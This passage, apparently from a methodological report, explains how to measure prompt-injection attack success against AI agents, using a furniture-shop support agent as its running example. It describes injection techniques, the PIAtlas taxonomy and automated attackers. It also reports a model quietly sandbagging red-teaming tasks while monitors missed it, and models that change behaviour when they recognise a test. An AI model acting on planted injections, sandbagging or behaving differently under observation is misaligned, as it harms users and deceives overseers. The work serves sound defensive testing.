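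Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising approaches and then use automation to work through the variations. The advice is sensible, but their data do not directly support it. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. The mixed group may have turned to scripts only after a challenge proved difficult, in which case their lower rate is weak evidence about whether the combination works.

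### How to divide the work

If people have an advantage that more computing power won't remove, it is probably in thinking of new kinds of attack, though the evidence is only suggestive. In the spring of 2025, people were already using a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel and credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding. In this attack, planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, and the target then acts on it. Zou and colleagues listed it among the common strategies in their contest, and in the late-2025 contest it had the highest success rate of the more than two dozen strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

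GPT-Red may well have discovered the trick independently, which would still be impressive, but published descriptions of it may also have been in the training data of the model GPT-Red started from. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried many different disguises and formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. So far, attacking models have mostly been good at finding the version of a known trick that works on a particular target. That is valuable because most real attackers probably reuse known tricks too.

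Models have a clearer advantage in work that has to be repeated. Whenever the shop changes its instructions, adds a tool or switches to a new version of the model, a vulnerability it had fixed could return. Human testers won't want to retry several hundred attacks each time. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate attacks in bulk for training GPT-5.6.

The supply of human testers may also be shrinking. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that attacks on agents take much more technical expertise to set up than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Fredrikson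 thinks newcomers without a technical background can still become competent, but will need more training than they once did.

AI developers still pay for human testing. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are among the sponsors of the new contest, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. NIST considers contests particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks, since fixed benchmarks reveal little more about them.

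The furniture shop can't train its own GPT-Red or offer $40,000 in prizes, but it can rent a general-purpose model, and OpenAI's results for such a model are encouraging. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average without access to the target, and did significantly better once it could test its drafts. The shop has a test copy of its agent, so it can give a rented model that access. The two security staff could run the model after every change and spend their time on questions it is unlikely to cover unprompted, such as whether a supplier's delivery note could carry instructions to the agent, or whether a wrongly cancelled order would do the shop more harm than a wrongly paid refund.

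## What an attack success rate measures

The furniture shop's two security staff now run a rented attacking model against their test copy after every change to the support agent. Each run produces an attack success rate, and they want to know whether a drop from 6% to 3% means the agent is safer. It might, but the rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Attempts and scenarios

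Suppose the staff write ten scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place to plant text and a harmful goal. The attacking model makes 50 attempts at each scenario. The rate per attempt is the share of all 500 attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of the ten scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

The same 2% success rate per attempt can produce very different success rates per scenario. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, then all 50 attempts at a scenario fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the attacking model should break about 64% of the scenarios. But if the ten successes all came from one scenario, the model has broken only 10% of them. In the first case the agent has a general weakness, while in the second it probably has one specific hole that the staff can find and close.

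Claude Opus 4.5 falls between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some cases must therefore have been much easier to break than others, and the model withstood all 100 attempts in more than a third of all cases.

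Comparing success rates is misleading when one attack gets more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the established one had a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small version of Llama 2, repeating each request 50 times with the model's output set to be unusually random. Their judge found at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model.

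The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that hides it in a story. The rewriting method's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it was allowed up to 25 replies from the target and the story method was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the story method's rate was 50 points higher.

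### Errors by the judge

Most attacks fail, so a judge that classifies nearly all of them correctly can still produce a badly inflated success rate. Suppose the attacking model makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. The judge catches 18 of the successes (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 failures (5%), so it reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. If the shop then fixes half the problem, so that only ten attempts succeed, the reported rate falls to about 5.9%, and the staff could easily conclude that the fix had barely worked.

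Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship:

reported rate = c × a + f × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the actual success rate, *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the staff label a sample of attempts by hand, they can estimate *c* and *f*, then calculate *a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). In the example, that gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

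The correction is unreliable if the judge makes different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. The judge reports failure rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

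Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 attempts on an agent that never did anything wrong. A high per-scenario success rate can therefore come largely from the judge's errors.

The crudest judges search a reply for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. When Nguyen and colleagues used this method on requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, they got a success rate of 96.0%. A model judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 replies the team read, the model had only translated the request back into English. Rule-based judges are still common. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of the judges built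 into garak, a popular open-source testing tool, rely on fixed rules. Erez and colleagues compared garak's own judges with a model judge on the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories.

Model judges are better, but how much better is disputed. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that one model judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance at telling real successes from false ones. When the researchers corrected the success rates of several attacks against one small model, an attack that tries a large number of random variations went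 from the highest rate to the lowest.

That test is harsh because it left out every reply that the first judge had labelled safe, including the obvious refusals. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to a complete set of 1,040 replies. All eight agreed on 928, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that a human labeller considered successful attacks. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% by the human labels for the two target models. One judge rated Llama 3 as clearly less safe than Llama 2, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

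Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions. One may count any reply that isn't a refusal, while another counts only text that could do harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm.

A testing tool's built-in judge can also inflate its success rate. Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* compared the built-in judges of three tools with an outside panel of three models. The built-in judges reported between 14% fewer and 147% more successes than the panel on the same attacks. DeepTeam ranked first by its own judge and last by the panel. Orq makes a competing tool, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone.

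### Checking what an agent did

Most of these studies are about chatbots, where the judge has to decide whether a text is harmful. Agents are often easier to judge because their actions leave records. The shop's staff can search the test ledger for refunds. They can also plant a made-up secret in the order database and check whether that exact string appears in an outgoing email.

Some benchmarks for agents combine the two kinds of judge. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) describes one in which a program checks the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent, and a model judge is used only when the outcome is free text. The model judge sees only the relevant passage and answers one yes-or-no question three times, and the majority answer decides. In the late-2025 Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues used program checks in 39 of the 41 scenarios. In most of them, a model judge also had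 to confirm that the agent's reply concealed the attack. The organisers carried over the judge's pass mark from earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

Model judges can do well when they have an agent's full record. *SynChain* (2026) reports that one agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and that all four errors were failed attacks it counted as successes. The paper's agreement statistics imply that either about 36 or about 68 of the attacks had really failed, so the judge miscounted about 11% or 6% of failed attacks. That error rate would matter little in a study where many attacks succeed, but if only 2% really succeeded, most of the successes the judge reported would be false.

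Attacking models are unreliable at grading their own attacks. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes a test by the security company Lasso in which attacking models claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%.

### Random seeds and the attacker's harness

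A program that searches for attacks makes many random choices, such as which earlier draft to revise. A number called the random seed determines those choices, so changing the seed changes the search. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds to compare two versions of a search program against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Alerts per run ranged from zero to 16. One version averaged 1.8 and the other 4.6, but neither was consistently ahead.

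Bhatt and colleagues describe this as an eightfold spread. The figure seems to come from one seed, with which one version produced 16 alerts and the other produced two. Sixteen is only about 3.5 times that version's own average, but that is still enough to make a single run misleading. However, an alert meant only that something suspicious had happened, and 70–90% of the alerts in the study's experiments were false, so some of the spread may reflect an erratic detector. In another experiment, the team gave the search program extra points for promising behaviour, and it produced 18 alerts but no verified attacks.

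The attacking model also has a harness, and Lasso mainly tested the effect of that harness. The company gave five attacking models 20 missions against simulated business applications. Each model tried each mission five times in each of two harnesses, for 1,000 runs. The two harnesses had almost identical average success rates, but by Lasso's count, changing the harness flipped the result in 43 of the 100 pairings of model and mission.

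With so few runs of each, luck could explain many of those flips. Suppose a flip means that one harness succeeded at least once in five runs and the other never did. If every run had a 20% chance of success, about 44 pairings in 100 would flip even if the harnesses were equally good. Missions differ in difficulty, so the number of flips due to luck is probably lower, but 43 is still weak evidence that the harness matters.

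Lasso's results for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, are much stronger evidence. Its attacks succeeded 22 times in an open-source harness and once in Anthropic's, which *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports as success rates of roughly 24% and 1%. Anthropic's harness needed a translation layer to work with other companies' models, and Kimi's attacks there ended after an average of one turn instead of 14. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. A tester who used Kimi only in Anthropic's harness would have concluded that the target was secure, when the attacks had actually failed because of a software incompatibility.

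### Assumptions about the attacker

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do. A permissive one gives the attacker advantages a real outsider would lack, which usually raises the success rate.

One such advantage is that in many tests the attacking model knows what the agent will be doing when it reads the planted text. A stranger who emails the furniture shop doesn't know whether the agent will find the message while tracing a sofa or while answering a complaint. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer got much of its advantage from tailoring injections to the task.

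The number of attempts also matters. An attacking model can try hundreds of drafts on a test copy, while a thief who sends the shop hundreds of strange emails may get noticed. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the effect of both repeated attempts and outer safeguards, which are protections that a developer adds around the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. A success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore means very little unless it is reported with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards used.

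A permissive threat model is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether anyone could break a defence, which is why Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The resulting rate is not a forecast of how often outsiders will succeed.

Fixed lists of attacks usually err in the other direction, by understating an agent's vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that try to keep an agent's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Most of the 12 defences in the study were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, yet adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Even so, *PIArena*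 (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier injection benchmarks and found that all of them relied on fixed attacks. A fixed list also can't reveal kinds of attack that it doesn't include.

A rate of zero needs the same caution. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But if attacks of the same strength worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still record no successes about one time in 20. The result also doesn't show how the model would handle stronger attacks or other settings. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

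### Targets that recognise a test

The shop's test copy uses fake customers and payments, and a capable model might notice. If it then takes more care than usual, the measured success rate will be too low. It might instead decide that nothing real is at stake and follow the planted instructions, which would make the rate too high.

Researchers can look for signs in the target's writing that it recognised a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) had a model read each prompt with the target's reasoning and answer, then rate the target's awareness of being tested from 1 to 7. Even a hedged remark that the scenario might be a test counted. A high score shows that the target voiced a suspicion, but not that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, a low score doesn't rule out suspicion.

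To measure how signs of a test affect the success rate, testers would have to run the same attacks with and without those signs. OpenAI's vending-machine exercise comes fairly close to this comparison, since GPT-Red practised on a simulation before it attacked the live agent. But the exercise covered only one agent and three goals, and it can't reveal attacks that failed in the simulation because the agent was more cautious there.

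### What to report with a rate

The shop's staff need an attack success rate to compare this month's agent with last month's, or their own agent with a competitor's, and they have to record how they measured it. If they only want to find security holes to fix, one verified refund to a stranger is enough to act on.

A report of an attack success rate should give the rate both per attempt and per scenario, with the raw counts and the number of attempts allowed. It should define success and explain how the judge decided. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing a model judge's instructions, version and pass mark, and checking it against a small sample labelled by people. Chouldechova and colleagues would report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each type of attack. The report should also state the attacking model, its harness, the number of seeds, the attacker's knowledge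 and access, the active safeguards, and whether the attacks could adapt. It should include any sign that the target recognised the test.

The shop could describe its test in a paragraph. The attacking model had ten refund scenarios and made 50 attempts at each with each of three seeds. It could write the body of one email and see only the agent's reply and whether money moved. The approval step for large refunds was on. The ledger showed improper refunds in 12 of 1,500 attempts, all in two scenarios, and the staff checked all 12 by hand. If they repeat the test next month and change only the agent, they can reasonably attribute a large change in the rate to the agent, though a drop from 12 successes to nine could be luck.

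## How much of the space of attacks a search covers

In the furniture shop's latest test, 12 of 1,500 emails got an improper refund. Those 12 might have used 12 different tricks, or they might all have impersonated the shop's manager in slightly different words. The success rate is 0.8% either way, but in the second case the staff have found one weakness and learned little about any others.

No search can try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate in *SoK* that there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of just 50 tokens. But the injections that work tend to rely on fairly few tricks, such as claiming authority or imitating a system message. The staff can therefore list the known tricks and count how many their search used successfully.

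### Coverage, success rate and wording

If the staff list 34 known kinds of attack and their search finds working examples of four, its technique coverage is 4/34, or about 12%. Each kind counts once, whether the search finds one working example of it or a thousand.

Variety of wording is different from coverage and can be a badly misleading substitute for it. Twelve emails could have hardly a phrase in common and still all impersonate the manager. The substitute is tempting because a program can easily measure the overlap between texts.

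Coverage counts only the attacks that worked, so a figure of 12% could mean that the agent resists the other 30 kinds or that the search barely tried them. The staff should also record what the search attempted. Running another search on the same agent helps too. If it succeeds with a kind of attack that the original search missed, the agent was already vulnerable to it.

### Why the weakest class matters most

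A thief needs only one kind of attack that works, so an agent is no safer than its resistance to the kind it handles worst. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality:

minimum of R(c) over all c in S ≥ minimum of R(c) over all c in C

C is the full set of attack classes, S is the set that a test includes, and R(c) is the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands the best attacker limited to class c. The lowest R(c) among the tested classes can't be lower than the lowest among all classes, so a test that skips the class the agent withstands least often makes the agent look safer than it is.

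Suppose the support agent withstands false claims of authority in 95% of scenarios, fake system messages in 90%, and instructions in a foreign language in 60%. A test without the foreign-language attacks gives a minimum of 90% instead of 60%. An attacker who can use all three kinds can break every scenario that is open to any of them, so if no scenario is open to more than one kind, the agent withstands this attacker in only 45% of scenarios.

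Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which an attacker did much better when it had to use one particular technique. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. That fell to 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, in which the planted text imitates part of the conversation. The general attacker had presumably spent too much of its effort on other techniques.

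### AutoPI and its taxonomy

Measuring coverage requires an agreed list of kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis published one, a taxonomy called PIAtlas, in October 2026. In November they released AutoPI, a search tool that works through it.

PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, regardless of where the text appears or what it asks for. For example, an attacker who wants a refund can keep the same request but change how the instruction is expressed, whom it seems to come from, how easily a filter could read it, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes, or the form of reply it demands. Each of these six is a class. The classes divide into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or faking a tool's output, and the techniques into 131 sub-techniques.

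AutoPI starts each scenario with one known attack. If that fails, an attacking model writes a short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in turn (AutoPI's copy of the list has one extra entry). It then writes up to three variants of each failed injection, using a judge's notes on what went wrong. The program stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario.

The main test used AgentDojo's 949 scenarios and an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner, the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, and AutoDojo, a search tool that supports only three of the benchmark's four workplaces. They also ran a version of AutoPI that skips the taxonomy and keeps rewriting the known attack.

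| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Average number of techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one known attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

The success rates compare attackers given equal computing power, and the technique counts come from the longest runs the researchers could manage. AutoPI got 91% of the techniques to work, and no rival passed 65%. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoDojo reached 21 techniques. A developer who ran all three rivals would have missed six techniques that worked for AutoPI, including encoding the instruction and switching to another language.

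That lead is probably smaller than it looks. A search with more successes has more chances to turn up a rare technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner then narrowed to 2.5 techniques (22.9 against 20.4). The lead was wider on scenarios that the known attack couldn't break (26.0 against 20.8).

Scoring AutoPI with the taxonomy it writes from is also somewhat circular. To limit this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection from its text alone, without telling it which tool had produced the injection. They also measured how much the injections differed in meaning, without using the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner tied with AutoPI on one such measure and beat it on another, but AutoPI led on both in the harder scenarios. The labelling may also have put AutoPI's rivals at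 a disadvantage, because safety filters blocked some of the texts. This removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios from the count and less than 1% of AutoPI's.

There is much less evidence from Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model from Anthropic. AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker broke five each. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes and nine techniques, compared with four classes and seven techniques for the best rival. But four of AutoPI's six successes came from the known attack it starts with, which alone covers three classes and five techniques. The attacks AutoPI wrote itself added two scenarios, two classes and four techniques, which is too little to rank the tools.

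AutoPI could try every sub-technique in every scenario against Haiku, so its low coverage on Haiku probably reflects the model's resistance more than a narrow search. However, Qwen3.6-35B wrote all the injections, and a stronger attacking model might have done better.

AutoPI also tries only one sub-technique at a time, while real attacks usually combine several. A typical attack in the public collections that Damianakis and Psounis examined uses three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques can form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, and AutoPI has not yet searched any of these combinations systematically.

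### ASPIRE and the number of distinct vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts vulnerabilities, a broader category than techniques. Each vulnerability is a combination of a harmful consequence, a method of injection and a place where the text appears. For example, an email that poses as a routine payment notice and gets the support agent to refund a stranger would be one vulnerability, and the same disguise in a supplier's delivery note would be another.

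Their tool, built at Google, keeps a map of how outside text could travel through an agent to a harmful action, and updates the map after each test. Two attacking models use it to choose what to test next. The explorer proposes combinations that nobody has confirmed, while the exploiter repairs near misses and extends attacks that already work. The researchers tried each alone and then both together, against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash:

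| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explorer only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who chose between the single searches by success rate would have picked the exploiter and found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The benefit of combining the searches is less certain, because each model has its own quota of tests, so the combined search may simply have run more tests.

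Success rate can also mislead a developer choosing a defence. On AgentDojo, a detector called PI-Guard reduced the tool's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while a defence called MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But across both benchmarks in the study, MELON eliminated 18 of the 96 vulnerabilities and PI-Guard eliminated 12. Neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

He et al. found 43 different harmful consequences, but their search covered only six ways an attacker might cause them. AutoPI searches more widely over methods than over consequences, because the benchmark fixes its goals, though it also fixes the places where AutoPI can put text. A claim about coverage is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what was counted.

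The 98.4% tool coverage reported in the summary of the ASPIRE paper applies only to tools that the agent uses to read things. For tools that change something, coverage was 57.8%. It fell to 42.9% on AgentDyn, a more complex benchmark, where the search exploited only seven of the 23 such tools in a simulated shop. The paper attributes the drop to actions that require several earlier steps. Refunds and orders are such actions, so the furniture shop's staff would need to know which tools the search had failed to reach.

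He and colleagues also ran two of the fuzzers described earlier on the same model, and neither succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests. The comparison is uneven because ASPIRE writes the user's request as well as the planted text, whereas the fuzzers had to work with the benchmark's fixed requests. A developer looking for weak points can reasonably choose both the request and the planted text, but an outsider can't, so the success rates in the table overstate what an outsider could achieve.

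### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning normally gives an attacking model the same reward for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first. An unfamiliar trick will probably fail and earn nothing, so training makes the model increasingly likely to repeat whatever worked early on. This happened to the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained hardest and to some of OpenAI's early attackers.

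In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model, RL-Hammer, to write prompt injections for a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools. It succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, but it tended to settle on a single pattern. In one published example, it produced the same text twice.

The team then added a reward for variety. They tried four measures of similarity, including overlap in wording, closeness in meaning and another language model's judgment. RL-Hammer learned to satisfy each of them while its success rate stayed at 97% or higher. For example, rewarding different wording reduced the overlap score from 0.56 to 0.02.

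When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the model had used the same strategy throughout. It had varied the wording by changing capital letters and swapping words, and the meaning by putting an irrelevant question in front of the usual instruction. An automated check would have rated these attacks as highly diverse, but a developer who trained a model on them might have taught it to resist only one trick.

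Technique coverage is harder to raise with superficial variants of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis argue that changes of case and irrelevant openings earn no credit, because the technique stays the same. But their taxonomy lists character changes and burying an instruction in noise as separate techniques, so such variants might earn some credit. Even then, each technique could raise the count only once, however many variants the attacker produced.

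Changes to training can widen a search more than a better score can. Wen and colleagues found that restarting with a different random seed could lead their attacker to a different strategy, so a developer could train several attackers and pool the results. Training against many defenders, as OpenAI does, also seems to help. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness.

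### What current searches reach poorly

Even an attacker with varied tricks can practise only on the situations its developers build. GPT-Red came from the largest safety training run documented at the time, yet Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. Smaller projects are unlikely to have done better on all three.

A customer could invent a history of complaints over several messages and ask for money only at the end, without any single message looking suspicious. GPT-Red practised some attacks of this kind, but most of the tools described so far write one piece of text and wait for the result. IPI Arena, the second benchmark in AutoPI's tests, contains only single-turn scenarios.

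Images matter to a shop whose customers send photographs of broken chairs. GPT-Red could generate images, and in one example it produced a convincing café receipt that contained a planted web address. AutoPI writes only text. PIAtlas would classify words in a photograph by their meaning, but it excludes images that an attacker has subtly distorted to mislead a model without any readable instruction.

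Networks of agents can fail in ways that testing one agent can't reveal. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Microsoft experiment in which one malicious message passed through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes. If the shop's agent exchanges messages with its suppliers' agents, the test copy would have to include those agents too.

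An attacker can manipulate an agent economically without making it disobey anyone. Huang and colleagues had one agent sell coffee beans to another. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. When asked to invent negotiating tricks, models produced conventional ones, such as opening with an extreme offer, and the sellers mostly resisted them. The researchers then gave a model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles as inspiration and got roughly 30,000 stranger strategies, including an invented treaty on coffee prices.

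With these strategies, the buyer got GPT-5 to sell at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The rates for the larger models are low, but GPT-5 had no losses in 1,000 negotiations without the strategies. If its true rate without them had also been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses would have been less than 1%.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, got much larger effects by rewarding an attacking model only for its own profit. In one game, two agents had to agree how to divide 100 units, and each had costs of 30, which left 40 units of profit to share. Before the search, the attacker typically made a profit of about 20. Afterwards it made 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so it must have taken 95 units and left its opponent with a loss of 25. Against GPT-5.2 it averaged 39.1, nearly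 all the available profit. These were simple games with 20 rounds per test, but a support agent that can offer discounts faces similar pressure.

A search that only rewrites text doesn't cover flaws in permissions or code. Liu and colleagues' fuzzer found its 34 flaws by reading the agents' code, and trying a list of persuasive techniques would not have found them. Faulty permissions can also be exploited without an injection. If the shop's £200 limit applies to each refund and nothing limits the number of refunds, a customer could ask for £150 ten times. Damianakis and Psounis point out that some harnesses restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it reads, and that rewording an injection can't test such a design. Testing it requires checking whether the restrictions themselves are right.

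### Can a list of known techniques be enough?

A taxonomy contains only techniques that somebody has already recognised, so a search could cover all 34 and still miss a new one that an attacker devises.

Damianakis and Psounis have a partial reply. They identified the parts of an injected text that an attacker can change while the request stays the same, and gave each part a class, rather than deriving their six classes from old attacks. If those are the only such parts, any new trick will be a new technique within an existing class. They call this a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and set conditions for adding a seventh class. None of the 1,488 categories they checked from 44 earlier classification schemes required one.

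The check is weaker than those numbers suggest. All the categories describe known attacks. The taxonomy also leaves out how the text reaches the agent, how an attack unfolds over several turns, and what the attacker wants, so an attack that was new only in one of those respects wouldn't count against it. An attack can become a new class only after it has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and by then real attackers may have been using it for some time.

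A search can also miss attacks within the broad classes it covers. The invented coffee treaty would probably count as a false premise or a claim of authority, both of which PIAtlas already includes. But AutoPI writes only one injection for each sub-technique and at most three variants of it, and would be unlikely to come up with a treaty. If all four attempts fail, the agent may still be vulnerable to another injection of the same type.

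Low coverage is therefore good evidence that a search was too narrow, but a search with high coverage may be too narrow as well. The shop's staff can use the list to find known techniques that their attacking model hasn't tried. To find techniques that aren't on the list, they need a search that doesn't start from it, and the work on economic games suggests one. They could reward the attacking model for extracting money from the test ledger by any means, then read the transcripts to see how it did it.

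## When the attacking model and the target share a training lineage

An attacking model that works without a list of techniques has to rely on what it learned in training. It's easiest for the furniture shop to rent that model from the company that supplies its support agent's model, because it already has an account there, but the two models will then have learned many of the same things. This could help the search, because an attack that works on one model often works on a similar one, but it could also narrow it, because a model may be unlikely to try a trick that it wouldn't recognise as a trick.

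### Degrees of relatedness

Training lineage covers several kinds of relationship, and two models may have more than one of them.

| Relationship | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Everything except their instructions and harness | GPT-5 attacking an agent that runs on GPT-5 |
| Derived weights | A starting point, followed by different training | GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, attacking GPT-5.5 |
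| Same family | Much of the design and training data | Two sizes of Llama 3.1 |
| Same developer | Some data and training methods, perhaps years apart | gpt-6-luna and gpt-4o-mini, both from OpenAI |
| Learning from outputs | Habits that one model picked up from the other's answers | A Qwen model that learned from a Llama model's answers |
| Overlapping data | Public text, including published accounts of attacks | Almost any two large language models |

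Similarity between models doesn't always follow that order. A model that learned mostly from a rival company's outputs might resemble the rival's model more than its own developer's earlier models. Buyers can't always find out about such links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. A company that deliberately rented its attacker and its target from different developers could still end up with two closely related models.

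### Capability and willingness

A related attacker may do well or badly for reasons other than lineage, most obviously capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, using two jailbreak techniques. Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often. For any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the capability gap. An attacker far behind its target rarely succeeded, and its chances rose steeply as the gap closed.

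That pattern could easily be mistaken for an effect of lineage. A developer's newest model should usually do well against the same developer's older ones simply because it is more capable. The capability gap also predicted success accurately, which suggests that lineage isn't the main influence on how often attacks succeed. Lineage might still affect which kinds of attack a model finds.

Models from one developer can differ greatly in capability. In the search by Hofer and colleagues, GPT-5 was a much stronger attacker than GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, against a small Qwen model.

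GPT-5-mini also often refused to write attacks, so some of that gap reflects willingness. Reluctance can be harder to spot than an open refusal. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If a model like that did badly against its own developer's agent, a tester might blame shared blind spots even though the attacker had hardly tried.

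### Attacks that transfer between similar models

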